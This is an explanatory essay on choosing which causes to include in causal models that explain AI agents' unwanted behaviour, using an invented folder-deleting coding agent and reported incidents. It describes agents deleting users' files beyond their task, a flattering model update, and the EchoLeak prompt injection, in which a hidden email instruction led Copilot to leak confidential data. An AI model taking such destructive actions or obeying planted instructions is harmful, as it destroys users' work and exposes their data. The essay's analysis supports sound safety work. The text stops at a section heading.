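# Choosing Which Causes to Include When Explaining an AI System's Behaviour for Safety

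## What a causal model of an AI system's behaviour contains

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system affect one another. It lets researchers work out what would happen if someone changed one part from outside and let the rest respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces these models to the 1920s, and especially to the biologist Sewall Wright. AI safety researchers use them to explain why a system did something nobody wanted and to choose a fix.

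Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to clean up a project folder. (A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write programs and run commands on a computer.) The agent deletes some leftover build files, as the researcher wanted. It then deletes a neighbouring folder called "old_runs", which holds a month of measurements and which the researcher never mentioned.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a real accident much like this one. A developer told a coding agent, Claude Code, to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test area contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to another place on the disk. The agent's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

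### From the command back to the developer

The immediate cause of the loss is a line of text. A language model cannot access a disk directly. It produces text, and a program around it runs any commands in that text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, a piece of text usually no longer than a word. The program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chance therefore played a part in the deletion. With different draws, the same model might have looked inside the folder or asked before deleting it.

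The probabilities depend partly on the context, which is all the text available to the model when it acts. That includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the researcher's request, the agent's own earlier steps, and the output of its tools, the programs it can call. In the invented case, a tool had just returned a file listing with "old_runs" in it, the system prompt urged the agent to finish jobs without needless questions, and the request was loosely worded. OpenAI warns in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety document released with the model, that instructions like "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data.

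The model turns a context into probabilities through a long computation with a very large set of numbers, called weights. The weights hold whatever the model has learned, and in ordinary use they do not change from one user to the next. Training sets them in stages.

In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the weights to make the true continuation more probable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names the broad sources of that model's training data: public internet material, material from third parties, and material that users, trainers and researchers supplied or generated. Text on that scale presumably includes many scripts in which a programmer deletes a folder called "old" without checking its contents. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which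 an assistant answers well.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards the outputs that scored well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes using RL on real programming tasks to train a coding agent, GPT-5-Codex, partly so that it would run tests repeatedly until they passed. If the invented agent's graders checked only whether the project still worked and looked tidy at the end, deleting one folder too many would never have lowered its score.

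People at the developer chose the tasks and the scoring rule, wrote the system prompt and decided which permissions the agent has by default. Many coding agents run in a sandbox, which stops their commands from reaching the rest of the computer. The default sandbox that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.2-Codex cuts off the network and confines file edits to the current project, though users can approve commands with full access. The researcher in the invented case had switched the sandbox off.

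### The chain as a graph

Each item in this story can become a variable, which is anything that can take more than one value. "Sandbox" is 1 (on) or 0 (off). "Weights" can take as many values as there are possible trained models. A causal graph joins the variables with arrows, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. For the invented case the arrows run like this:

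- developer's decisions → pretraining data, fine-tuning data, RL tasks and rewards → weights
- developer's decisions → system prompt → context
- researcher's request, tool outputs → context
- context, weights → command
- developer's decisions, researcher's settings → sandbox
- command, sandbox → files lost

The developer's decisions influence the loss of the files through the weights, the system prompt and the sandbox default. They are therefore a common cause, a variable that influences at least two others and so makes them vary together. A company that rewards speed in training may well also use the system prompt to tell the agent to work quickly, so an analyst comparing several companies' agents would struggle to separate the effects of training from those of the system prompt.

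The command also affects the next command, because it changes the disk, the next file listing reflects the change, and that listing enters the context. The usual kind of graph does not allow a path of arrows from a variable back to itself, so modellers give every step its own copy of the variables. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) does this for simple game-playing agents. In its model, an agent's memory at each step depends on its memory at the previous step and what it has just observed, and its action depends on its memory.

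An arrow marks that one variable depends on another without saying how. For that the modeller writes a structural equation, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right. Two will do here:

files lost = command × (1 − sandbox)

command = f(context, weights, U)

In the first equation, "command" is 1 if the agent issues the command to delete "old_runs" and 0 otherwise, so the folder is deleted only if the agent issues the command while the sandbox is off. In the second, f is the model's whole computation, and U is everything else that affects the command, here mostly the random draw. Nobody can write f in a readable form, but anyone with the weights can run it.

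The weights never vary within a single session, so an analyst of that session can treat them as part of f in these equations. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this. It models one run of an agent with structural equations, reruns a single step under the same model, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, so it can find only causes inside that run.

To ask about training, one has to turn the weights into a variable. *Discovering Agents* (2022) supplies a vocabulary for this. It separates object-level variables, such as the context and the command, from mechanism variables, which set how the object-level variables depend on one another. The weights are a mechanism variable for the command, and the RL reward is another, further upstream. The paper also draws arrows between mechanism variables, which breaks a common assumption in causal modelling, that mechanisms are independent.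 For trained systems that seems right: change the reward, and the rule by which the model picks commands changes with it. (Training reaches the command only through the weights, which makes it tempting to stop at them; whether one may is a question of its own.)

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, we can replace the sandbox variable's equation with sandbox = 1. Files lost then becomes 0, but the command stays at 1 because no arrow runs from the sandbox to the command. This means the agent still issues the command, but it fails. In a real system, the system prompt may mention the sandbox, in which case the graph also needs an arrow from the sandbox to the command.

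A counterfactual is a claim about the one session that took place, such as "if the sandbox had been on, the folder would have survived." Checking it means computing the result with the sandbox on and the same context, weights and random draw. The claim "if the graders had taken off points for deleting unmentioned files, the folder would have survived" is far harder to check, because different grading would have led to different weights. Checking it requires a second training run or an argument that can replace one.

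### Observing and intervening

Analysts usually begin with records of what a system did, which can be misleading. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning* gives an example: a person who sees the lights on in a house infers that someone is home, but a person who switches them on does not. In causal notation, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases in which X happened to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x.

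Déletang and colleagues measured the difference between observing an agent and intervening on its environment. They used two agents, A and B, trained to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. In A's training mazes, the pill was on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes that kept A's pairing, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor. When they put it on the left, B still went left with probability 0.996, but A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because it had learned to follow the floor.

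In the untouched mazes, a pill on the left always came with sand, so the observed 0.996 applies only to sand floors. More footage from those mazes could not reveal x, the probability that A goes left for a left-hand pill on grass. After the intervention, about half of the left-hand pills lie on sand and half on grass, so the new figure is an average over both: ½ × 0.996 + ½ × x = 0.536. This makes x about 0.08.

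The same problem can arise with a log of coding sessions. Suppose that sessions without a sandbox end in lost files far more often than the others. The missing sandbox may explain the whole difference, or users may switch the sandbox off for the jobs, such as big clean-ups, in which agents issue the most dangerous commands. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* why the log cannot settle this. Recorded frequencies do not determine how those frequencies would change under new conditions, so every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation alone cannot test.

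Intervening is often easy with software, at least. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had the new model write the last reply in each. This changed the weights but kept the context the same. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 through the same simulation and compared the two results, so that errors in the procedure would not be mistaken for effects of the new weights. The rates of most kinds of disallowed content did not change significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%.

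### Causes without end, and the choice of repair

Moving the pill shows that agent A follows the floor, which it does because of the mazes it trained on. An analyst who modelled only the test maze would change the maze to keep sand and left-hand pills together, while one who also modelled the training mazes would retrain the agent on a better mix of mazes.

The invented deletion has many more causes that a model could include, and they can be traced back indefinitely. For example, the researcher was in a hurry, the operating system deletes folders without asking, and the developer released the agent in March because a competitor had released one in February. A usable model leaves out nearly all of these, in one of two ways. The modeller can hold a factor fixed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does in its model of a gas grill, where the equations assume there is enough oxygen to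 feed the flame. Or the modeller can put the factor into U with the rest of the unexplained variation. Neither does much harm if the factor is constant or varies independently of everything in the model. But if the factor influences two of the included variables, it is a hidden common cause, and the analyst may attribute to one of them an effect that it does not have.

Real incidents have more candidate causes than an explanation can include. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how an agent testing a clean-up script deleted a week of Sebastien Guillemot's work, most of which he later recovered. The test code used the same variable name for the test and for the clean-up after it. Anthropic's software had judged the script risky and automatically moved the session from the company's Fable model to Opus 5 and then to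 Opus 4.8. Guillemot had earlier rejected a more careful design as too complicated, and he had no daily backup. The article suggests that the change of model contributed because Fable is the better coder. That is plausible, but testing it would require rerunning the session with Fable left in place.

A developer sometimes addresses a behaviour in both the model and the software around it. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* discusses reports that its coding model would delete and recreate a file when an edit failed, which causes problems if the agent is interrupted between the two steps. OpenAI planned to train future models not to do this and, within about a week, to change the software around the current model to limit risky sequences of edits.

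The file deletions of July 2026 are a harder case. Users reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files, and Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described the company's findings in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Most often the user had turned on full access and was running without the sandbox or automatic review. GPT-5.6 tried to create a temporary directory by redefining $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake", which in effect puts it in U. According to The Decoder, the repairs were new documentation, a push towards safer permission modes, and extra safeguards. They all fit a causal model whose only variables are the permissions, the sandbox and a slip in the command.

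Other evidence points to a cause further upstream, in the model itself. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's pre-release simulations, the rate of destructive behaviour was 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 0.003% for GPT-5.5. This category is broader than the $HOME mistake, and Vaughan still recommends the sandbox. But chance alone is a poor explanation for a sixfold rise between models, and the sandbox would not change the tendency in the weights, which could still cause harm when another user has a good reason to turn on full access.

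An analyst who includes the weights and training in the causal model can consider other fixes, some of which OpenAI had already tried. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when they encountered edits a user had made while they were working. So it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also added instructions to the prompt. For GPT-5.6, it relied on training and dropped the extra cautious prompting. On a test of whether models avoid overwriting users' data, OpenAI reports scores of 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.88 for GPT-5.5, where higher is better. Both the weights and the approach to prompting had changed, so the two scores cannot show how much either mattered. OpenAI has since found a later model, GPT-6 Astra, significantly less likely to take potentially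 destructive actions. The same problem is larger here, because a new model can differ from the old one in its data, rewards and much else at once.

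## Deciding what the model must explain

"Why did the agent delete the folder?" can mean several things, and the arrows worth drawing in a causal graph depend on which one the analyst wants to know. Before drawing the graph, the analyst therefore writes the question as a full sentence that specifies whether it concerns a single act or how often the behaviour occurs, what to compare the behaviour with, and which situations the answer has to cover.

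### One act or a rate

The question of why an agent deleted "old_runs" in the invented session concerns one context, one set of weights and one random draw, and the draw may be part of the answer. If the question is how often agents do this, the answer is an average over random draws, and OpenAI's pre-release simulations of destructive behaviour help answer questions of that kind.

A change of model can explain why destructive actions became more common without explaining every one of them. At the rates OpenAI found, 100,000 simulated cases would contain about 19 destructive ones with GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 with GPT-5.5. Suppose the new model fails wherever the old one would have failed, and in 16 more cases. Then 16 of the 19, or 84%, happened because of the change of model, but we can't tell from the rates which 16. (If the new model also avoids some of the old failures, the share is higher.)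 So a user who lost files in similar work would have good grounds to suspect the new model, but no proof that the old one would have avoided the loss.

### Compared with what

In *Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. People who ask such questions usually leave a comparison unstated. *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, which builds on van Fraassen's account, uses the question of why Adam ate the apple. Hunger would explain why he ate the apple rather than nothing, but not why he ate it rather than a pear. The alternatives that did not happen, such as eating a pear, are called the "foils" of the fact.

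The explanation for the lost folder also depends on the foil, the alternative we compare the deletion with. The folder's name may explain why the agent deleted "old_runs" and not the source code next to it. The name does much less to explain why the agent deleted the folder instead of asking, and the system prompt's line about needless questions is a better candidate for that. Neither helps explain why this model deleted a folder that the previous model would have left alone, since both models would have had the same listing and the same prompt.

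A factor that is the same on both sides of a comparison cannot, by itself, explain the difference between them. The psychologists Cheng and Novick (1991) credit this contrastive idea to the philosopher Germund Hesslow, among others. Their own version measures how much the probability of the effect changes between cases with the factor and cases without it. Hesslow (1984), in *What is a Genetic Disease?*, applied the idea to medicine. In a country where everyone drinks milk and a few people lack the enzyme that digests it, the gene explains why only some people have lactose intolerance symptoms. Where nearly everyone lacks the enzyme and only some drink milk, drinking milk explains who gets sick.

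The reply *Comments on Hesslow's 'What is a Genetic Disease?'* accepts that a factor's importance depends on the chosen background, but suggests that Hesslow goes a little too far. It also warns that a clinician who looks only at the gene may miss an environmental factor whose removal would prevent the disease. Similarly, an analyst who looks only at a model's weights can miss the sandbox's role in its behaviour.

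For an AI system, the choice of comparison limits what the analyst can find:

- Running the same model on another prompt can reveal causes in the context. It cannot reveal causes in training, because the weights never change.
- Running an earlier model on the same context can show that something about the weights matters. It leaves open which of the many differences in training was responsible.
- A sibling model shares most of its training with the first and differs in a known step, such as one batch of fine-tuning data. Comparing the two can isolate that step, provided that nothing else differs.

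The range of situations matters for a similar reason. Philosophers often call a lit match the cause of a fire and oxygen only a background condition. Cheng and Novick found that people do not call a factor a cause when it is always present. In a company where everyone runs agents without a sandbox, the missing sandbox explains none of the variation in lost files. If the comparison also includes a company that uses sandboxes, the missing sandbox may explain most of the variation.

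For the invented agent, a finished question might be "In clean-up jobs with full disk access, why does the current version delete folders the user did not mention in one job out of 50, when the previous version did so in one out of 500 under the same system prompt?" The weights belong in the graph for this question because they differ between the two versions, and the sandbox does not because both versions have full disk access.

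### What the answer is for

Which question to ask usually depends on what someone intends to do with the answer. The list of causes for the loss of "old_runs" is different for each of four common purposes.

| Purpose | Comparison | Causes to include | Causes to hold fixed or leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the behaviour in the deployed model | The same weights in different surroundings | Sandbox, permissions, system prompt, wording of the request, behaviour of the file tools | Training data, rewards |
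| Train the next model | The same training with one change | Graders that checked only the final state of the project, a lack of RL tasks containing files to leave alone, scripts in the pretraining text | This researcher's settings |
| Forecast behaviour in new situations | The same weights in situations nobody has tried | The features of a folder that prompt deletion, and any part of training that helps to identify them | The developer's reasons for choosing its rewards |
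| Assign responsibility | What each person ought to have done | The researcher's decision to switch off the sandbox, the default permissions, the warnings, the choice of graders, the decision to release, and what each person knew | The random draw |

When the aim is to stop the behaviour today, the analyst can mostly take the weights as given. The exception is when the developer might return to the previous model. Even then, the graph needs only one variable for the weights, with the values old and new, because the developer can switch models without knowing why they differ.

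Training the next model requires a more general description. The developer cannot do anything about one researcher's hurry, but users are often in a hurry and word their requests loosely, and the developer can build training tasks that reflect this. OpenAI made a fix of this kind when it used a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits during training.

Forecasting is hard because several accounts can fit the same incident. The agent may delete whatever looks out of date, or whatever its graders never checked. Both accounts predict the loss of "old_runs", but only the first gives much reason to worry about a recently edited folder with "old" in its name. To tell them apart, the analyst has to vary the name, age and contents of folders, or find out what the graders checked. Without such tests, a forecast based on how Déletang and colleagues' agent A behaved in its original mazes would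 have failed as soon as the floor no longer matched the pill.

Judging responsibility requires norms about who should have done what, and structural equations don't contain them. *What Explains Causal Selection* (Woodward, 2026) describes an experiment in which a professor and an administrative staff member take pens from a secretary's desk, leaving none for writing down an important message. Administrative staff are allowed to take pens and professors are not. People rate the professor's act as more of a cause, although the staff member's act mattered just as much. By the same logic, a researcher who switched off the sandbox against company rules will look like more of a cause than one whose company had no rule, even though the same equation describes how the files were lost in both cases. Lawyers have no formula for this either. According to Lipton, the legal theorists Hart and Honoré thought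 people were much better at telling causes from mere conditions than at explaining how they do it. The causal model can establish what would have happened if each person had acted differently, but the standard of conduct has to come from outside it.

### Why the lists do not merge into one cause

Van Fraassen argues against pooling the four lists to look for the real cause, using an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician blames haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder the brakes, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. The planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines clearer sight lines, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubs fixed and imagines better brakes. Nobody can hold the brakes fixed and vary them at the same time, so choosing between these two explanations means choosing which counterfactual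 to consider.

That is right about the phrase "the cause", but one graph can still contain both the brakes and the shrubs. According to the equation for the lost files, either switching the sandbox on or withholding the command would save the folder, but the analyst can't tell from the equation which of the two to call "the cause".

People choose a headline anyway, and they do so fairly predictably. The philosopher David Lewis dismissed the practice as "invidious discrimination" and declined to theorise about it. Woodward thinks Lewis was wrong to expect no pattern, and discusses a measure that Icard and colleagues proposed in 2017. It scores a cause C by combining how necessary it is for the effect with how sufficient it is, and weights the two by how often C is absent and present:

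score(C) = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

When an effect needs both C and another cause A, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is the probability of A. The score becomes 1 − P(C) + P(A) × P(C), which is higher for the rarer cause. Suppose the agent issues a dangerous command in 1 clean-up out of 1,000 and users switch the sandbox off in 300 out of 1,000. The command scores 0.9993 and the missing sandbox 0.7003, so most people would blame the command. If the missing sandbox were the rarer event, they would blame that. (When either cause alone is enough, the preference reverses and people pick the more common one.)

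One explanation of this habit is that it directs people to the best place to intervene. Here it directs them to the wrong place, at least for the user, who can switch the sandbox on or off but has no such control over the command. Woodward also accepts that people's choices sometimes differ from the ones their goals would justify. His paper separates these choices from the earlier decision about which variables to put in the model. The analyst should choose the variables first, because a cause that seems too ordinary to mention may still be the one that somebody can change.

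In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall proposes that a trade-off between abstraction and stability can provide a principled way to select causes, rather than leaving the selection to interests alone. Even if this trade-off can determine which causes best explain a given event, the analyst must still choose which event to explain and what to compare it with.

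### Immediate causes and historical ones

Biologists have argued for decades over a version of this problem. On the night of 25 August, a warbler left the biologist Ernst Mayr's summer home in New Hampshire and flew south. Mayr (1961) lists four "equally legitimate" causes of its departure. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic makeup that makes it respond to certain signals, while the screech owl nesting beside it lacks it and stays all year. The shortening days had made the warbler's body ready to migrate. Finally, a mass of cold air had arrived that day.

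Mayr calls the bird's physiological state, the day length and the cold air proximate causes. The winter food shortage and the genes are ultimate causes, which have a history and entered the species through natural selection. He thinks a complete understanding needs both kinds, and that many heated arguments in biology came from opponents who were answering different questions. In one of his examples, earlier writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding a young tadpole thyroid gland makes legs grow at any time, but both explanations can be right.

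Two teams investigating "old_runs" can also both be right if one blames the loosely worded request and the other blames the graders. Mayr's distinction explains why, but it does not determine which cause belongs in the graph or whether a historical explanation is true. Graders who cared only about tidiness would explain the deletion, but so would many careless scripts in the pretraining text.

The weights also fit awkwardly into Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. They are present when the model acts, as the warbler's genes were on the night it left. Mayr counts the bird's genetic disposition as an ultimate cause, but he also writes that ultimate causes are responsible for the evolution of the genetic code, which makes the code their product. The graph of the lost folder avoids this problem by giving the weights their own node.

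Later biologists accepted that the two sorts of cause answer different questions but criticised Mayr for keeping them strictly apart. *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes* makes this criticism, and *Cause and effect in biology revisited* connects his scheme to current debates over development, cooperation and niche construction (the ways organisms alter their own environments). The criticism also applies to AI systems. In RL the grader scores the model's own attempts, so a file listing that led to a careless deletion during training can affect the weights used in every later session. Users' conversations can also end up in the next model's training data. An analyst can ignore this feedback loop when studying one session, but probably not when studying a series of models.

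Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, makes a different distinction, between triggering and structuring causes. When somebody moves a mouse and the cursor moves, the mouse's movement is the triggering cause. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than, say, changing the volume. In the invented session, the file listing may have been the trigger. Training is a structuring cause, since it explains why a listing like that one leads to a deletion.

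Structuring causes can also be present during the session. The line in the system prompt about needless questions and the sandbox setting, which determined whether a command could reach the files, both affected how the agent responded to the listing. An analyst who equated "structuring" with "training" would miss two of the easiest repairs.

Dretske's distinction has a limit when it is used to explain a single incident. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common criticism of his earlier work on the mind, that he explained why one type of mental state causes one type of movement, when his critics wanted to know what happened in each individual case. Likewise, evidence that training gave a model a habit of deleting old-looking folders explains why such folders tend to disappear, but it does not establish that the habit caused a deletion in one particular session,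 where the agent may have mistyped a path.

### A framework for incidents involving AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) turns some of these distinctions into a practical checklist. It draws on accident investigation, especially an aviation scheme that sorts causes into organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. The checklist has three categories.

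**System factors** come from development and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI hypothesised that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together caused the flattery. A graph that included only one of those changes could have missed the cause.

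**Contextual factors** are specific to a deployment. They cover the task (vague instructions, a tight budget), the tools (too much access, missing error messages) and the information, which may be false, inaccessible or planted by an attacker.

**Cognitive errors** are failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out an action properly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms for visible flaws in a system's output, without assuming that the system thinks like a person. This category needs the most care in a causal model, because a statement like "The agent misunderstood the request" may only redescribe the wrong command and add no cause. A cognitive error should be included as a node if there is separate evidence for it, such as a false assumption in the model's written reasoning before the command. That evidence is imperfect, because written reasoning does not always match the process that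 produced the action.

Their division also differs from the graph of the lost folder in how it treats the system prompt. Ezell and colleagues count the system prompt as a system factor because the developer supplies it by default in every session. In the graph, it feeds into the context because the model receives it as text. Both treatments are defensible, but an analyst who uses the two together should state which one applies.

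They try the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The scaffolding had failed to filter the input or block the output, and the attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read. Public accounts don't establish whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The answer matters little for blocking such emails today, but it matters much more for training the next model, because the two failures call for different training examples.

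To fill such gaps, Ezell and colleagues ask for three bodies of information:

- Activity logs should contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including prompts, tool results and written reasoning.
- System documentation should identify the exact version and its settings, such as the random seed. Change logs should record the data, feedback, learning methods and code behind each update.
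- Tool information should cover what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before, during and after the incident.

Incident reports could include redacted logs, while developers keep the complete logs for a default period and give them to investigators on request. Some logs are currently kept only briefly or not at all. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing.

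Because the default covers all sessions, not just the bad ones, it would also preserve the comparison cases needed to answer a contrastive question. A database of incidents alone cannot show whether vague requests are more common before a deletion than before a harmless clean-up. The framework is less useful for questions of responsibility. Its aviation model has a level for organisational influences, but none of its own categories covers who approved a release or what warnings they had, and the information collected under it would not normally show this.

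Ezell and colleagues admit that system and contextual factors can be hard to separate. A reward function, for example, is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise putting a factor under whichever heading best helps to identify a repair, or under both if necessary, since a developer might redesign the reward or communicate the task's goal more clearly. This works for a checklist meant to generate hypotheses, but it makes the categories a poor basis for statistics, because a claim that most incidents have system causes would partly reflect which repairs the investigators had in mind.

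## Tests for including or leaving out a cause

Most of the tests for which candidate causes belong in a graph come from interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). It starts from the commonsense idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E.

The phrase "in the right way" needs a precise definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Low air pressure lowers the reading and also brings storms. If someone sets the dial at random, the reading no longer matches the storms. But if they first check the air pressure and set the dial according to it, the reading still matches, even though turning the dial has no effect on the weather. This is a problem for some earlier theories that defined causes through free human action, because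 someone who sets the dial this way acts freely and still gets a misleading result.

Woodward instead lists the conditions that make a change an intervention. Suppose the analyst of the "old_runs" case wants to know whether the system prompt's line about needless questions affects how often the agent deletes folders, and edits the line out of some sessions. The edit is an intervention if it meets four conditions:

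- It alone determines whether the line is present. This fails if the agent's software sometimes puts the line back.
- It affects deletions only through the line. This fails if the edit also removes a neighbouring sentence about backups.
- Nothing that affects deletions in another way also decides which sessions get the edit. This fails if only the most careful teams remove the line.
- It leaves the other causes of deletion, such as the weights and the sandbox, as they were. Variables that lie between the line and the deletion may change, because the line works through them.

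The line is a cause of deletions, in the circumstances tested, if such an edit changes how often they happen. The size of the effect is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(deletion | do(line present)) − P(deletion | do(line absent))

A human doesn't have to make the change. The analyst would learn just as much if a software fault dropped the line from random sessions. Critics have called the account circular because its four conditions are themselves causal. The account therefore can't define causation in non-causal terms, but the test is still informative because the analyst can check the conditions without already knowing whether the line affects deletions.

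### Can the variable be changed?

The analyst has to be able to say what changing the variable would mean, though the change need not be practical. Woodward counts the moon's gravity as a cause of the tides, even though it may be physically impossible to move the moon without also disturbing the oceans directly, because Newton's theory predicts how the tides would differ if the moon moved. By the same reasoning, a training reward can be in the graph even if nobody can afford to retrain the model.

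Some variables also fail because changing them could mean several things with different effects. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, which adds together kinds of cholesterol that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind rises. "Training history" has the same problem. Changing it could mean dropping a batch of data, altering a reward or reordering the stages, and each might have a different effect, so the analyst should split it into separate variables. Replacing one model version with another is a clear change, even though it bundles many differences together.

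Character traits are also doubtful as causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some theorists would replace "being a raven causes blackness" with a claim about genes and biochemical pathways, which we know how to alter. "The agent deleted the folder because it is reckless" should be replaced in a similar way, perhaps with a claim about graders that never penalised careless deletions.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) add in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that no two variables should be logically related. Saying "hello" does not cause saying "hello" loudly, and nobody can say it loudly without saying it. An analyst should therefore not put both "deleted a folder" and "deleted a folder without asking" in one graph. The analyst can use "deleted a folder" and "asked first" instead, because either can occur without the other.

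### Does changing it change the outcome?

At minimum, interventionism requires only that some intervention on a cause's value would change the outcome or its probability in the circumstances of interest. Because a language model's output is partly random, checking this usually means comparing how often the outcome occurs across many runs with and without the change.

A real cause can appear to have no effect when its direct and indirect effects cancel out. Suppose training an agent to ask for confirmation prevents some deletions but also annoys users, who respond by granting full access, which leads to other deletions. If a is the training's direct effect on deletions, b is its effect on access, and c is the effect of access on deletions, the total effect is a + bc, which can be zero. An analyst who dropped the training from the graph would fail to predict that it helps in a product where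 users cannot grant full access. The analyst can detect the direct effect by varying the training while holding access fixed.

Removing a cause can also have no visible effect when a backup takes over. Geneticists sometimes disable a gene and see no change because a second gene becomes active and produces the same trait. They find the first gene's role by keeping the second inactive throughout the experiment. Similarly, two batches of training data could each teach an agent the same habit, so removing only one would leave the habit intact.

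### Is it described in the right detail?

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "The red colour caused the peck" seems better than "the scarlet colour caused the peck", because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. Yablo calls this requirement proportionality, meaning that a cause should have enough detail for its effect and no more.

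Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, considers both claims about the pigeon true but the scarlet claim a poorer explanation, because it omits some of what the pecking depends on. Franklin-Hall had found a flaw in Woodward's earlier version of the requirement. A colour variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, matches the behaviour perfectly, since the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, but the variable leaves out every other colour. Woodward accepted the point and now judges a claim by how fully it captures the dependence without adding any that does not exist.

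A test of the invented agent can go wrong in the same way. If the analyst tries only folders called "old_runs" and "src", and the agent always deletes "old_runs" and keeps "src", the result looks perfect but gives no information about how the agent treats "archive" or "backup_2".

Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, questions how much the label on the cause matters. A hook holds 20 pounds, and a 32-pound picture falls off it. Yablo's requirement favours "it weighed more than 20 pounds" over "it weighed 32 pounds". Hitchcock would separate the actual value from the rule:

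W = 32

F = g(W), where g is 1 above 20 pounds and 0 otherwise

Together these fully describe how the fall (F) depends on the weight (W) without changing the variable. Weight in pounds is also the more useful variable because the cost of shipping the picture depends on it. Woodward agrees that explaining several effects together may require a finer description than explaining one of them alone.

The right level of detail for a training reward seems to depend on which behaviours the causal graph covers. An analyst studying only deletions may need just a two-valued variable for whether the grader checked files that the task did not mention. If the graph also covers how long the agent works and how often it asks questions, the grader's full scoring rule is probably a better variable. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* considers the opposite move, "lossy compression", in which people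 leave out differences that they judge insignificant. That judgement has to reflect the stakes, because rounding the rates to "almost never" would have hidden the sixfold rise in destructive behaviour that OpenAI found between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Stability, specificity and common causes

A causal relation is stable to the extent that it holds when other conditions change. A delete command destroys files only if the sandbox is off, so that relation is unstable. The causal graph should still include the command, but it should also include the sandbox, because the command's effect depends on it. Long causal chains are often unstable because every link has to hold, but a distant cause can be more stable than a near one. For example, a training reward that makes an agent careless in every setting is a more stable cause than a phrase in its prompt that misleads it in only one.

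A cause can be specific in two senses. It may give fine control over the effect, as a volume dial does but an on/off switch does not, or it may have few other effects. The amount of pretraining text is not specific in the second sense, because changing it would alter almost everything the model does. Specificity is useful for choosing among genuine causes, mainly because it helps predict a repair's side effects. An unspecific cause can still be a good target. Smoking, for example, harms people in many ways, which makes reducing it more worthwhile.

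The analyst then checks each pair of variables for a hidden common cause. For example, agents that write "quick tidy-up" in their plans might delete more folders because curt requests lead to both the phrase and the deletions. If the graph leaves out the request, the analyst might train agents not to write the phrase and find that they delete just as many folders. The analyst can either add the request to the graph or insert or remove the phrase at random, which breaks its connection with the request. Randomising lets the analyst estimate the phrase's own effect without modelling what causes it.

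### Are the values serious possibilities?

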